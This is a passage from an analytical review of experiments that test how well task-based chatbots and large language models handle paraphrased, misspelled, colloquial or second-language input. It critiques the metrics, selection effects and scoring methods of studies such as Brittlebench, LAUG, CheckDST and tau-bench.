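A failure on a paraphrase counts against the chatbot only if the paraphrase still expresses the original intent. In the study by Guichard and colleagues, four judges assessed BoTest's paraphrases. At least one judge accepted 56% of the generic paraphrases and 53% of the informal ones, a majority accepted 27% and 40%, and all four accepted only 16% and 20%. The judges disagreed so often that a set filtered by one would still have seemed unfair to another.

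After this result, the team decided that people should filter the program's ten best candidates for each message. The team says it used ten candidates from then on, but in describing the AirlineBot study it mentions filtering only the survey messages by hand, not the paraphrases. Ten candidates of each kind for 60 training messages would make 1,200 paraphrases, and the study used 300, so somebody probably did filter them, though the thesauruses may also have offered fewer than ten candidates for some messages. Even then, Guichard and colleagues concede that people could dispute whether "delete" is a valid way to ask for a cancellation, but they defend such words as useful for handling non-native speakers.

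Knowing English isn't always enough to tell whether two messages should get the same label. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) at Facebook studied requests about weather and alarms. They point out that "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" could pass as paraphrases, but their data has a separate intent for each, so a chatbot is right to label them differently. The team therefore had two people label each variant of a message afresh instead of reusing the original label. A third person settled disagreements, and the team dropped variants that were meaningless or ambiguous.

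Unless people check that altered messages still fit their labels, wrong labels can look like failures of the chatbot. Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, altered requests to voice assistants in ten ways, each time adding a filler such as "like" or replacing a word with a supposed synonym or a similar-sounding word. To find synonyms, they removed a word, had BERT suggest replacements, and kept those of the same part of speech. For "buy" in "let me buy it", the suggestions include "sell". Fourteen language researchers then checked a sample in two groups. They found the intent label reasonable for 89% and 86% of the altered messages, compared with about 98% of unaltered ones.

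The better of the two models lost about four points of intent accuracy after one random alteration to each message. The share of doubtful labels rose by about ten points, so bad labels alone could explain that loss. Bad labels alone don't explain the much larger losses on the details of a request, called slots, because the researchers found about 94% of the altered messages' slot labels reasonable, close to the figure for unaltered messages.

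### Losing the details more often than the intent

Three other experiments altered messages on a large scale. LAUG, a toolkit by Liu and colleagues, changes single words, rewrites the whole message with a language model, adds hesitations and self-corrections, or converts the text to synthetic speech and back. The team applied it to MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants. In *RADDLE*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) took conversations from the same collection but paid crowd workers to write, for each message, a paraphrase, a wordier version, a shorter version and a version with typos. In *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024) wrote 18 rules that turn standard German into colloquial German, for instance by adding an article to a name ("der Franz Kafka") or putting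 the surname first ("Kafka Franz").

| Experiment and system | Alteration | Human check | Score on original and altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, BERT | Rewriting; simulated speech recognition | Annotators accepted 95% to 99% of samples, depending on the alteration | F1 for intents and details: 93.4 to 88.5; 93.4 to 82.4 |
| Peng and colleagues, SOLOIST | Paraphrases; typos | People wrote the variants | All details so far correct: 53.2% to 40.3%; 53.2% to 22.7% |
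| Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, Stack-Prop+BERT | One random filler, synonym or similar-sounding word | 14 researchers judged the labels of a sample | Intent accuracy: 93.3% to 89.1%; intent and all details correct: 80.6% to 59.0% |
| Artemova and colleagues, average of six models | All 18 German rules at once | Two native speakers gave average fluency ratings of 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5 | Intent accuracy: 76.4% to 71.8%; F1 for details: 69.4 to 47.8 |

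The sizes of these drops aren't comparable, because the scores differ in strictness. F1 gives credit for each detail the system gets right. Joint goal accuracy, the score Peng and colleagues use, gives credit only if the system has correctly recorded every requirement the user has stated so far.

The drop in performance that Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues measured depended heavily on how they scored the same answers. They added a phrase such as "if you can" or "please and thank you" to the end of each message. Averaged over three collections, the better model's intent accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.7%, and its F1 for details fell from 88.2 to 75.0. The share of messages for which it got the intent and every detail right fell from 80.6% to 40.3%. Their headline finding that accuracy can drop by up to 40% comes from this last measure.

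On one of the three collections, SNIPS, the share fell from 87.9% to 13.1%, yet the model still chose the right intent 97.7% of the time. Many SNIPS requests end with a name, as in "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist", and the model may have treated the extra words as part of the name. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues conclude more generally that the models depend on the position of words in the sentence. However, one of the phrases they added, "right now", is in some requests a real time that the assistant should record.

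The German study also found a larger loss on details (21.6 points of F1) than on intents (4.6 points of accuracy). Its models had been trained on English and received German requests only in the test. When Artemova and colleagues trained them on German, the loss on details shrank to 6.3 points, while the loss on intents hardly changed. Much of the original loss on details therefore came from the lack of German training data and would not affect a chatbot built for German customers.

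Applied together, the 18 rules also produce German that probably nobody speaks, since some of the features belong to different regions. Applied one at a time, they lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points on intents and 2.8 on details, but some rules affect very few messages. Artemova and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not reproduce any particular dialect and leave out differences in vocabulary and spelling. The native speakers' ratings also depended on region. For one rule about verb order, one rater gave the sentences an average of 1 out of 5 and the other gave them 5. The first rater had not known the construction before the study.

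The number of words changed is a poor guide to how far a model's score falls. LAUG's rewriting replaced 74% of the words and lowered BERT's score by 4.9 points. Its simulated speech recognition changed only 15% of the words but lowered the score by 11.1 points, probably because it altered 41% of the details, such as turning "leicester" into "lester". Liu and colleagues often counted the garbled name as the correct answer, so the system still had to pick it out. Among the hesitations, repeated words did not lower the score. Self-corrections, which the team had placed on the details to mislead the models, accounted for 5.1 of the 7.4 points that BERT lost.

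Typos did the most damage in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. Their best system, SOLOIST, builds on GPT-2 with extra training on conversations, but it had only 50 training examples for each subject, such as hotels, so it reasonably represents a chatbot whose developers have little data. When typos affected 10% of the restaurant messages, joint goal accuracy fell from 67.0% to 42.7%. A misread message can also cause errors in later turns, because the system carries the wrong detail forward.

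An airline that measures only intent accuracy would miss most of these losses.

### Higher accuracy with less robustness

Qi's team found that intent classifiers ranked almost the same on unfamiliar messages as on ordinary ones. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) found that the ranking reversed for systems that record the details of a request. Their toolkit, CheckDST, takes its paraphrases and hesitations from LAUG and adds a third test, which scrambles the letters of names so that no system can have seen them before.

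Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so Cho and colleagues count a success only when the system is right on both the original and its variant. This is worst-of-k accuracy with k = 2.

| System | Original messages | Original and paraphrase | Original and hesitant version | Original and scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 62.3% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 16.5% |
| ConvBERT-DG | 62.0% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 16.2% |
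| BART-DST | 52.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| SOLOIST | 54.8% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 10.7% |
| MUPPET-DST | 54.9% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

TripPy and ConvBERT-DG mostly copy details from the conversation, while the other three systems generate them as text. The copying systems led by at least seven points on the original messages but trailed by about the same margin once the paraphrases were counted too. A buyer who relied on ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen a system that coped worse with rewording. But a copying system would still have been the right choice if the buyer's customers mentioned many unfamiliar names, so a single robustness score would also be misleading.

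Cho and colleagues saw a similar conflict within individual systems during training. They tested saved versions of TripPy and BART-DST at intervals over ten passes through the training data. Accuracy on the original messages kept rising after the second pass, but most of the robustness scores levelled off or fell. Developers usually keep the version with the best accuracy on held-out clean data, which in this experiment favoured the less robust versions.

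These results are stronger evidence against relying on average accuracy than a drop alone would be. If every system lost ten points on altered messages, the one with the highest ordinary score would still be the best.

### Tests built from failures

Einolghozati and colleagues report one of the largest drops in accuracy in this group of experiments. Their system got the intent and all details right for 87.1% of ordinary test messages but only 29.2% of altered ones. They altered the messages mainly by translating them into Spanish or Czech and back into English. They kept only the altered messages for which the system predicted a different intent than for the original, and then had people label them.

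The 29.2% is therefore accuracy on messages that the team selected because they were likely to fail. Suppose the team had generated 1,000 valid paraphrases, and the system was as accurate as usual on those that didn't change its prediction. If 50 of them changed the prediction, accuracy on all 1,000 would be about 84%, three points below the ordinary score. If 300 did, it would be about 70%. Accuracy on the selected set would be 29.2% in both cases. To estimate how often the system would fail in use, an operator would need to know how often the prediction changes and how often customers write such messages.

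Einolghozati and colleagues labelled only a selected set of paraphrases because they expected genuine failures to be sparse among random ones, and labelling them all by hand would have wasted most of the effort. That expectation suggests a much lower failure rate among random paraphrases than the 71% on the selected set. The selection also leaves out variants on which the system still got the intent right but a detail wrong, which was the more common kind of failure in the experiments above.

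Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the altered messages are chosen for difficulty. Alongside their random alterations, they made a hard set by choosing, for each message, the alteration that left a separate BERT model least confident in the correct answer. The share of messages with the intent and every detail right was 80.6% on the originals, 59.0% with random alterations and 28.9% on the hard set, so more than half of the total fall came from choosing difficult variants. Some of those variants may have been difficult because the alteration changed the meaning, since a good model should have little confidence in a label that no longer fits. The team also thinks the hard set may contain more noise.

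A hard set is still useful for comparing repairs, because it concentrates on messages that need repairing. But if the set consists of one system's failures, any other system will tend to do better on it simply by making different mistakes. A comparison by Einolghozati and colleagues helps to rule this out. Combining five copies of the original system, trained from different random starting points, raised accuracy on the hard set only from 29.2% to 31.2%. Adding translated paraphrases to the training data raised it to 40.3%, so most of that gain was probably real.

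### Adding variants to the training data

Guichard and colleagues made two retrained versions of AirlineBot. One received the 300 paraphrases of its training messages, and the other received 90 more survey messages, 15 for each intent. The team then measured robustness with paraphrases of the test messages, and recall with survey messages that no version had trained on.

| Measure | Original training data | 90 survey messages added | 300 paraphrases added |
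|---|---|---|---|
| CancelFlight, robustness to informal wording | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| CancelFlight, robustness to generic wording | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| BookFlight, robustness to generic wording | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CancelFlight, recall on ordinary messages | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CheckTime, recall on ordinary messages | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| CheckWeather, recall on ordinary messages | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
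| FindFlight, recall on ordinary messages | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Training on paraphrases fixed the fault that paraphrases had exposed, but the rise from 0.36 to 0.95 doesn't prove that AirlineBot had become better at informal language in general. Although the messages in the robustness test were new, their substitute verbs came from the same thesaurus as those in the training paraphrases, so the training data probably already included "nix" and "axe". A fairer test would have kept some of these verbs out of the training data.

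The repair may also have made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary messages, since recall for CheckTime fell from 0.83 to 0.67. This could be chance, because the three CheckTime figures match 10, 11 and 8 correct answers out of 12, which would make the fall a difference of two messages. But FindFlight lost recall too, and these two intents had received the fewest paraphrases. CancelFlight ended up with 90 training messages, against 38 for CheckTime and 37 for FindFlight. An uneven training set can bias a classifier towards the larger intents, so it would be better for developers who try this repair to add equal numbers of variants to each intent.

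The extra survey messages raised recall on ordinary messages for four of the six intents and lowered it for none, whereas the paraphrases raised it for none. But the survey messages helped much less than the paraphrases with informal cancellations. Guichard and colleagues reasonably conclude that paraphrases should supplement new data, not replace it.

Losses on ordinary messages were smaller in larger experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of original and altered messages, its average F1 on the four altered test sets rose from 87.0 to 91.1, and its score on the original test set stayed at about 93.3. Einolghozati and colleagues' system lost 0.7 points on ordinary messages while gaining its 11 points on the hard set. When they also trained the system to produce similar internal scores for a message and its paraphrases, the loss grew to 3.5 points and the gain on the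 hard set increased by only one point.

Training a chatbot on one kind of altered message does little to help it with another. Liu and colleagues left each kind out of the training mixture in turn. BERT scored 92.7 on hesitant messages when the mixture included hesitant speech and 85.2 when it didn't, slightly below the 86.0 it scored with no altered training data. Einolghozati and colleagues found limited transfer. Training on translated paraphrases raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.0% on variants from a different kind of generator. A developer who trains a chatbot on typos should therefore not expect it to handle slang better.

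Liu and colleagues also checked their artificial alterations against human speech. They had people speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. BERT's F1 was 65.2, compared with 93.4 on the original test set and an average of 87.0 on the altered ones. The recogniser's mistakes contributed to this fall, and many recordings combined several difficulties that LAUG tests separately. Training on the altered messages raised the score to 69.1, recovering about 4 of the 28 points lost. The team reviewed BERT's errors by hand and found that 29% were unrelated to robustness. Varied wording was the most common problem, contributing to 21 errors before the extra training and 20 afterwards.

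## Experiments that reword or distort prompts to large language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that changing the wording of a prompt, the text a model receives, can lower a large language model's score, even though such a model learns from far more text than any intent classifier, including plenty of slang and misspelling. Because of that training, developers might expect it to understand "pls scrap my tkt" where the airline's task-based chatbot fails. The drop in score ranges from a fraction of a point to nearly the whole score, depending on the model, the task, the kind of change and how researchers mark the answers.

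Nearly all of these experiments use exam questions, mostly multiple choice, because such questions are easy to mark. The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. None of the experiments includes the flagship models released since then, so the results don't show whether the strongest current models lose points in the same way.

### Spaces, typos and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. It tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from the second half of 2025, and six open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are below what it can achieve.

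The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos and stray spaces. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reword the questions. The table shows some of the results as the average number of percentage points each model lost across the six benchmarks. A minus sign marks a gain.

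| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Very common words removed | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
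| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| New sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −3.2 |

Typos lowered every model's score by several points, and larger models were not much more robust. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost 7.5 points, the same as Qwen3-32B. But the typos were severe. By default, the program gave each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos. To add runs of spaces, it had a 10% chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character. Few customers type like that, so an airline should expect smaller losses from ordinary carelessness.

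The distorted questions remained answerable, at least by a lenient standard. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example because the program had split the phrase "greater than". Three people judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it.

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to any model's score except GPT-5's. Claude's score barely changed, and Llama 3.1-8B did better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to natural rewording, or that GPT-4o made the questions easier by paraphrasing them in more standard language. If GPT-4o did make them easier, paraphrases written by a language model are a poor substitute for customers' own words.

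The same changes lowered scores much more on HumanEval, a programming test. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the distortions into its code, producing errors such as "numbe r" that stop the code from running. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, padding lowered the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added material such as a persona raised Llama 3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Neither the drops nor the gain would be visible in an average over tasks.

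### Why the largest drop overstates the effect

Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of changes with two measures. If A₀ is accuracy on the clean questions and A₁ to Aₘ are the accuracies under the m changes in a group, then

Drop = A₀ − min(A₁, …, Aₘ)

Range = max(A₁, …, Aₘ) − min(A₁, …, Aₘ)

Claude's Drop for word-level changes is 6.49 points, its loss from runs of spaces. Its average loss over all six word-level changes is 3.2 points. By the definition above, its Range would be 6.30, but the published figure is 6.49, so the team seems to have included the clean score in the calculation.

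The headline finding, that performance can fall by about 21%, is a more extreme case of the same choice. It comes from the smallest Llama model and the change that hurt its performance most, which was putting quotation marks around the prompt. Claude lost 1.9 points from the same change, and GPT-5 lost 0.8.

Choosing the largest of several drops also makes random variation look like an effect of wording. Suppose wording has no effect on a chatbot's score, but the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. Testers run the chatbot once on the clean messages and once on each of six altered sets. The lowest of the six scores will on average be about 1.3 points below the clean score, and the gap between the highest and lowest of all seven will average 2.7 points. Testers who reported these as Drop and Range would wrongly conclude that wording matters.

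Kodavali and Singh (2026) found variation of about this size in *LANTERN*, where they distorted the same benchmarks three times, with different random choices each time. The standard deviations they report for MMLU are 0.47, 0.48 and 1.01. This variation comes partly from which words the program distorted, and an LLM-based chatbot that samples its answers randomly adds more.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so they could not subtract this noise. Their confidence intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, but don't cover variation between repeated runs. Noise is unlikely to explain Claude's loss of 6.49 points, because the team averaged over thousands of questions and two other word-level changes each caused losses of more than four points. Noise could easily explain Claude's Drop of 0.38 for paraphrases. Claude's three paraphrase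 results were losses of 0.08 and 0.38 and a gain of 0.07.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Ten of the 15 changes, ranging from a few spaces around punctuation to a complete rewording, each lowered its score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. Because such different changes had such similar effects, the cause may be something other than wording that the altered runs had in common. Repeated runs on the clean questions would help to settle this.

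Testers have two simple remedies. They can run the clean messages as many times as there are altered sets, find the largest drop among those runs, and subtract it from the largest drop among the altered sets. Or they can find the most harmful change on half of the messages and measure its harm on the other half. Luck that made a change look bad on the first half won't carry over to the second.

Brittlebench also reports a brittleness score that doesn't depend on the worst case. The score is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from a model answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The rest of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. The score is about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

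That share can mislead, because it also depends on how many questions the model always gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers eight of ten questions correctly in every version, gets one wrong in every version, and gets the last right in half of its versions. The brittleness score is 0.025/0.1275, or 20%. If developers fix the question that always failed, the score rises to 0.025/0.0475, or 53%, although the chatbot has become more accurate and no less stable. Romanou and colleagues make a related point when they attribute the high brittleness scores of MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to models having reached similar levels of competence on them.

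### More realistic typos

People rarely mistype half the words in a message, so results at lower typo rates are more useful to the airline. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, inserts or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It doesn't change numbers. Readers of English found 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 sentences with typos from a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout.

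The team tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, far weaker than the best commercial models, on tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics and translation in 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% of their scores, for the largest of Google's Gemma models, and 9.9%, for the smallest Gemma. Larger models did not always lose less, since the small and large Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

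English was among the languages least affected by typos. The Gemma models' average score on English tasks rose from 56.4 to 57.5, while their score on Russian tasks fell from 57.3 to 50.5. Qwen's score on Bengali fell from 38.3 to 31.6. An airline that tested its chatbot only in English could underestimate the trouble that typos cause customers who write in other languages.

The way the typos were generated also made a large difference. On mathematics problems with seven typos for every ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors and 12.0% with the simpler program's. Zhao and colleagues think models may already have seen human-like typos in their training data. A tester who scatters random letters will then find more failures than real customers would cause.

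### Second-language English and scores that rise

Many customers who write to an airline are still learning the language they write in, and they also make typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the two together in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used a program to rewrite questions in the style of beginners with eight different first languages, for example by dropping articles and breaking subject-verb agreement, and then added typos with MulTypo. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models on six benchmarks.

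Typos alone had a fairly small effect on GPT-5.2, whose MMLU score fell from 85.7% on clean questions to 84.9% with one typo for every ten words and 80.8% with seven. The second-language versions lowered the score much more, to between 68.8% for Arabic speakers' English and 73.7% for French speakers'. Arabic-style English and the heaviest typos together lowered it to 64.1%. This loss of 21.6 points is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses, 16.9 and 4.9. The paper's text describes the combined effect for GPT-5.2 on MMLU as clearly smaller than the sum, but its own table of scores does not show this.

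A drop of 12 to 17 points in a strong model would matter a great deal to an airline with customers around the world. But Liu and colleagues report no check that the rewritten questions kept their meaning, and one pattern in the results suggests that some did not. On GSM8K, the second-language versions lowered accuracy by about the same amount in all four models, 19 to 22 points. Heavy typos lowered it by 5 to 7 points in the strongest models and by 18 or 19 in the weaker ones. Stronger models usually recover better from bad input, as they did with the typos. If the rewriting had removed something a problem needs, such as a quantity or the relation between two quantities, no model could have recovered it, and accuracy would have fallen about equally in all of them.

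On other tasks the models did differ. GPT-5.2 followed the instructions in 78.4% of ordinary prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow exact instructions, but in 64.3% of the second-language prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2's score barely changed, from 74.7% to 74.1%. Loss of meaning therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless GPT-5.2 relied on details that DeepSeek didn't need. A human check of a few hundred rewritten prompts, like the one Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues did for voice assistants, would show how much of the drop in scores isn't due to lost meaning.

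Distorted input doesn't always lower a model's score. Kodavali and Singh put typos into 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in four multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU fell as the typos increased, by up to 10.6% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten answer options, two versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters scored higher with typos than without. On MUSR, a set of reasoning problems, Phi-4 lost up to 9.8% while two much weaker models improved slightly. On GPQA, scores rose and fell without a pattern.

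Kodavali and Singh interpret the gains as a sign of resilience, but a simpler explanation is that a weak model on a hard test already guesses on many questions. Typos can't make a guess much worse, so the model's score changes mainly by chance. Similarly, a chatbot that handles refund requests badly might seem robust to misspelled ones because it gets few requests right even without typos.

### Failures question by question

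Most of the results so far are averages over altered questions, which can hide changes on individual questions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions that a model had answered correctly. They had another model paraphrase each question five times and counted how many the first model then got wrong. They included a paraphrase only if a third model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it had kept the meaning.

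Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 247 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Given one paraphrase of each question, it failed on 84 (34%). Given five paraphrases of each, it failed at least once on 182 (74%). If each paraphrase had failed independently 34% of the time, about 216 questions would have had at least one failure, so the failures were only partly clustered on certain questions. A tester who tried one paraphrase per question would have missed more than half of those 182 questions.

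These paraphrases came from a small model without special training. Yu and colleagues then trained it by rewarding paraphrases that kept the meaning and led to a wrong answer. The count for Llama rose from 84 to 136 with one paraphrase and from 182 to 215 with five. Like the hard sets in the experiments on task-based chatbots, the trained paraphrases are useful for finding faults but are a poor guide to how often customers will meet them.

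GPT-5 did much better even on the trained paraphrases. Of the 645 TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly, it got 6.2% wrong under one paraphrase and 14.6% wrong under at least one of five. If the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted a few paraphrases that had changed the question, or marked a few good answers wrong, those mistakes could account for much of the 6.2% but would hardly affect the 34% for Llama.

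The method also selects questions in a way that exaggerates failure. If a model answers a question correctly only half the time, the question is counted when the model happens to get it right on the first attempt, and the model may then fail on the paraphrase for reasons unrelated to the wording. Yu and colleagues could have measured this effect by asking the original question again. Their count also leaves out questions that the model first got wrong but would have got right if they were reworded.

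A second experiment in the same paper avoids this selection by including every question. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to eight paraphrases of each short factual question from the SimpleQuestions collection, and Qwen3-8B answered them. The team then trained Qwen3-8B further on paraphrases of other questions from the collection and tested it again.

| Share of questions or paraphrases answered correctly | Before extra training | After extra training |
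|---|---|---|
| Average over all paraphrases | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Questions right in every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Questions right in at least one paraphrase | 42.0% | 36.0% |

Before the training, the model's average accuracy was 21.6%, but few individual questions had a success rate near that figure. The model could answer 42% of the questions in at least one wording but only 5.7% in every wording. The training raised the average by less than five points but more than tripled the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, a strict measure similar to worst-of-k accuracy. The share answered correctly in at least one wording fell, so the model had mainly become more consistent rather than learned more facts. A developer who saw only the average would have missed most of this improvement. The gain carried over to PopQA, another collection of factual questions, where the strict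 measure rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

### Whether rankings survive

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on five paraphrases, written by GPT-4o mini, of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. Scores declined significantly, but the ranking of the models remained relatively stable. This offers some reassurance to an airline choosing between models, which may not care if all of them lose five points on reworded messages as long as the best one stays best.

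However, a stable order is easy to achieve with 34 models this different. Their average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%, and no plausible effect of wording would lift a model from the bottom to the top. The six lowest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, at about the level of guessing. A buyer would choose among the top five, which were only about a point apart, and reordering those five would hardly affect a correlation over all 34. Also, the strongest of these models date from 2024.

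Romanou and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged 0.82 for typos, 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, and 0.63 for line breaks at both ends of the prompt.

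The two findings are compatible. The 63% figure includes any swap, however small, on any single benchmark. When the scores from the same paper are averaged over the six benchmarks, nine of the 15 changes, including all six word-level changes, leave the order of the six models unchanged. Each of the other six changes swaps one pair of adjacent models. Qwen3-32B stays in first place under 14 of the 15 changes, and Claude Opus 4.5 stays ahead of GPT-5 under all 15.

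So a buyer can usually trust an average over many benchmarks to separate models that are far apart, but a lead of one or two points on a single benchmark may depend on the wording of the questions. Stable rankings also don't help an operator who has already chosen a model and wants to know how many customers it will misunderstand. The systems that Cho and colleagues tested, which record the details of a request, did change order by large margins, so rankings may not be stable on every task.

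### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording measured in such experiments comes from two common ways of marking answers. One compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without checking what it would have written. The other searches the model's text for an exact string, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which are the standard instructions around a question. When a language model judged the answers by meaning instead, scores varied much less between templates and the rankings of the models agreed more closely.

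Several results in Brittlebench fit this explanation. Its scoring program reads only the option that the model puts in a marked field. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B's average score fell to 21.9%. A confused model guessing among four options would still score about 25%, so Llama probably often failed to fill in the field as instructed.

In the main results from Romanou and colleagues, three word-level changes, including typos, lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points from a clean score of 78.6%. A separate analysis left out questions for which their program could not find an answer in Claude's text. There, the same changes lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. The answers the program could not find may well explain part of the difference, though the two analyses also differ in other ways, including the weight each benchmark gets. Reasoning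 step by step before answering made Claude only slightly more robust, with a loss of 2.4 points rather than 2.8.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 showed the clearest contrast between IFEval and AlpacaFarm. Seven typos for every ten words cut its score from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, where a program checks whether the reply obeys exact instructions. The same density of typos lowered its score only from 92.2% to 91.4% on AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares the reply with a reference answer. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring. A typo in an IFEval prompt can corrupt a word that the reply must contain, and the AlpacaFarm judge may miss a decline in quality because it compares GPT-5.2 with a much weaker reference.

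The argument about scoring has limits. Hua and colleagues varied the template, which the airline's developers write once and can test in advance, but customers vary the message itself. GPT-5 also failed on some questions in the paraphrase experiments of Yu and colleagues, even though a language model marked the answers. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model also marks, heavy typos lowered GPT-5.2's average score from 4.40 to 4.18, and second-language English lowered it to 3.93.

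A wrong format can also be a real failure. If the airline's chatbot has to pass a booking number to the reservation system in a fixed form, a reply that a person would understand but the system can't read leaves the ticket uncancelled. But a strict string match would count harmless differences as failures when the chatbot only has to explain the refund rules. Testers should mark each answer by what its recipient needs, whether that is a customer or another program.

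### Wording, repeated runs and several turns

Because an LLM-based chatbot can also fail on a reworded message by chance, testers need to repeat the same task without changing it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a suitable measure in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an LLM-based agent handles requests such as changing an airline booking. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

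pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a pass^8 below 25% on tasks for an online shop, although it succeeded in about 60% of single attempts.

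Pass^k resembles worst-of-k accuracy, but it is measured over repeated runs of the same task rather than variations of a message. In *τ-bench* the distinction is less clear, because the simulated customer can phrase the same request differently each time. A low pass^8 there may come from the agent's randomness, the customer's wording, or both.

Testers can separate the effect of wording from randomness between attempts by sending several wordings of a message several times each. Suppose the chatbot always handles "I need to cancel my ticket" correctly but handles "pls scrap my tkt" correctly only half the time. Its success rate over both wordings is 75%, and the variance of a single result is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The difference between wordings accounts for 0.0625 of this, and randomness between attempts at the same wording accounts for the remaining 0.125. If testers sent each wording only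 once, they could not separate these parts and would attribute the whole variance to wording. Romanou and colleagues derive a division of the variance into wording, randomness between runs and question difficulty, but they assume that the randomness is negligible and therefore describe their figure for wording as an upper bound.

Tests that reword a single message also miss what happens when a customer gives the details bit by bit. Someone might write "I need to change a flight", then "the one to Lisbon", and two messages later "but it has to be a morning flight". In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. They tested 15 models, including the leading commercial ones of early 2025. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they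 received the whole instruction at once.

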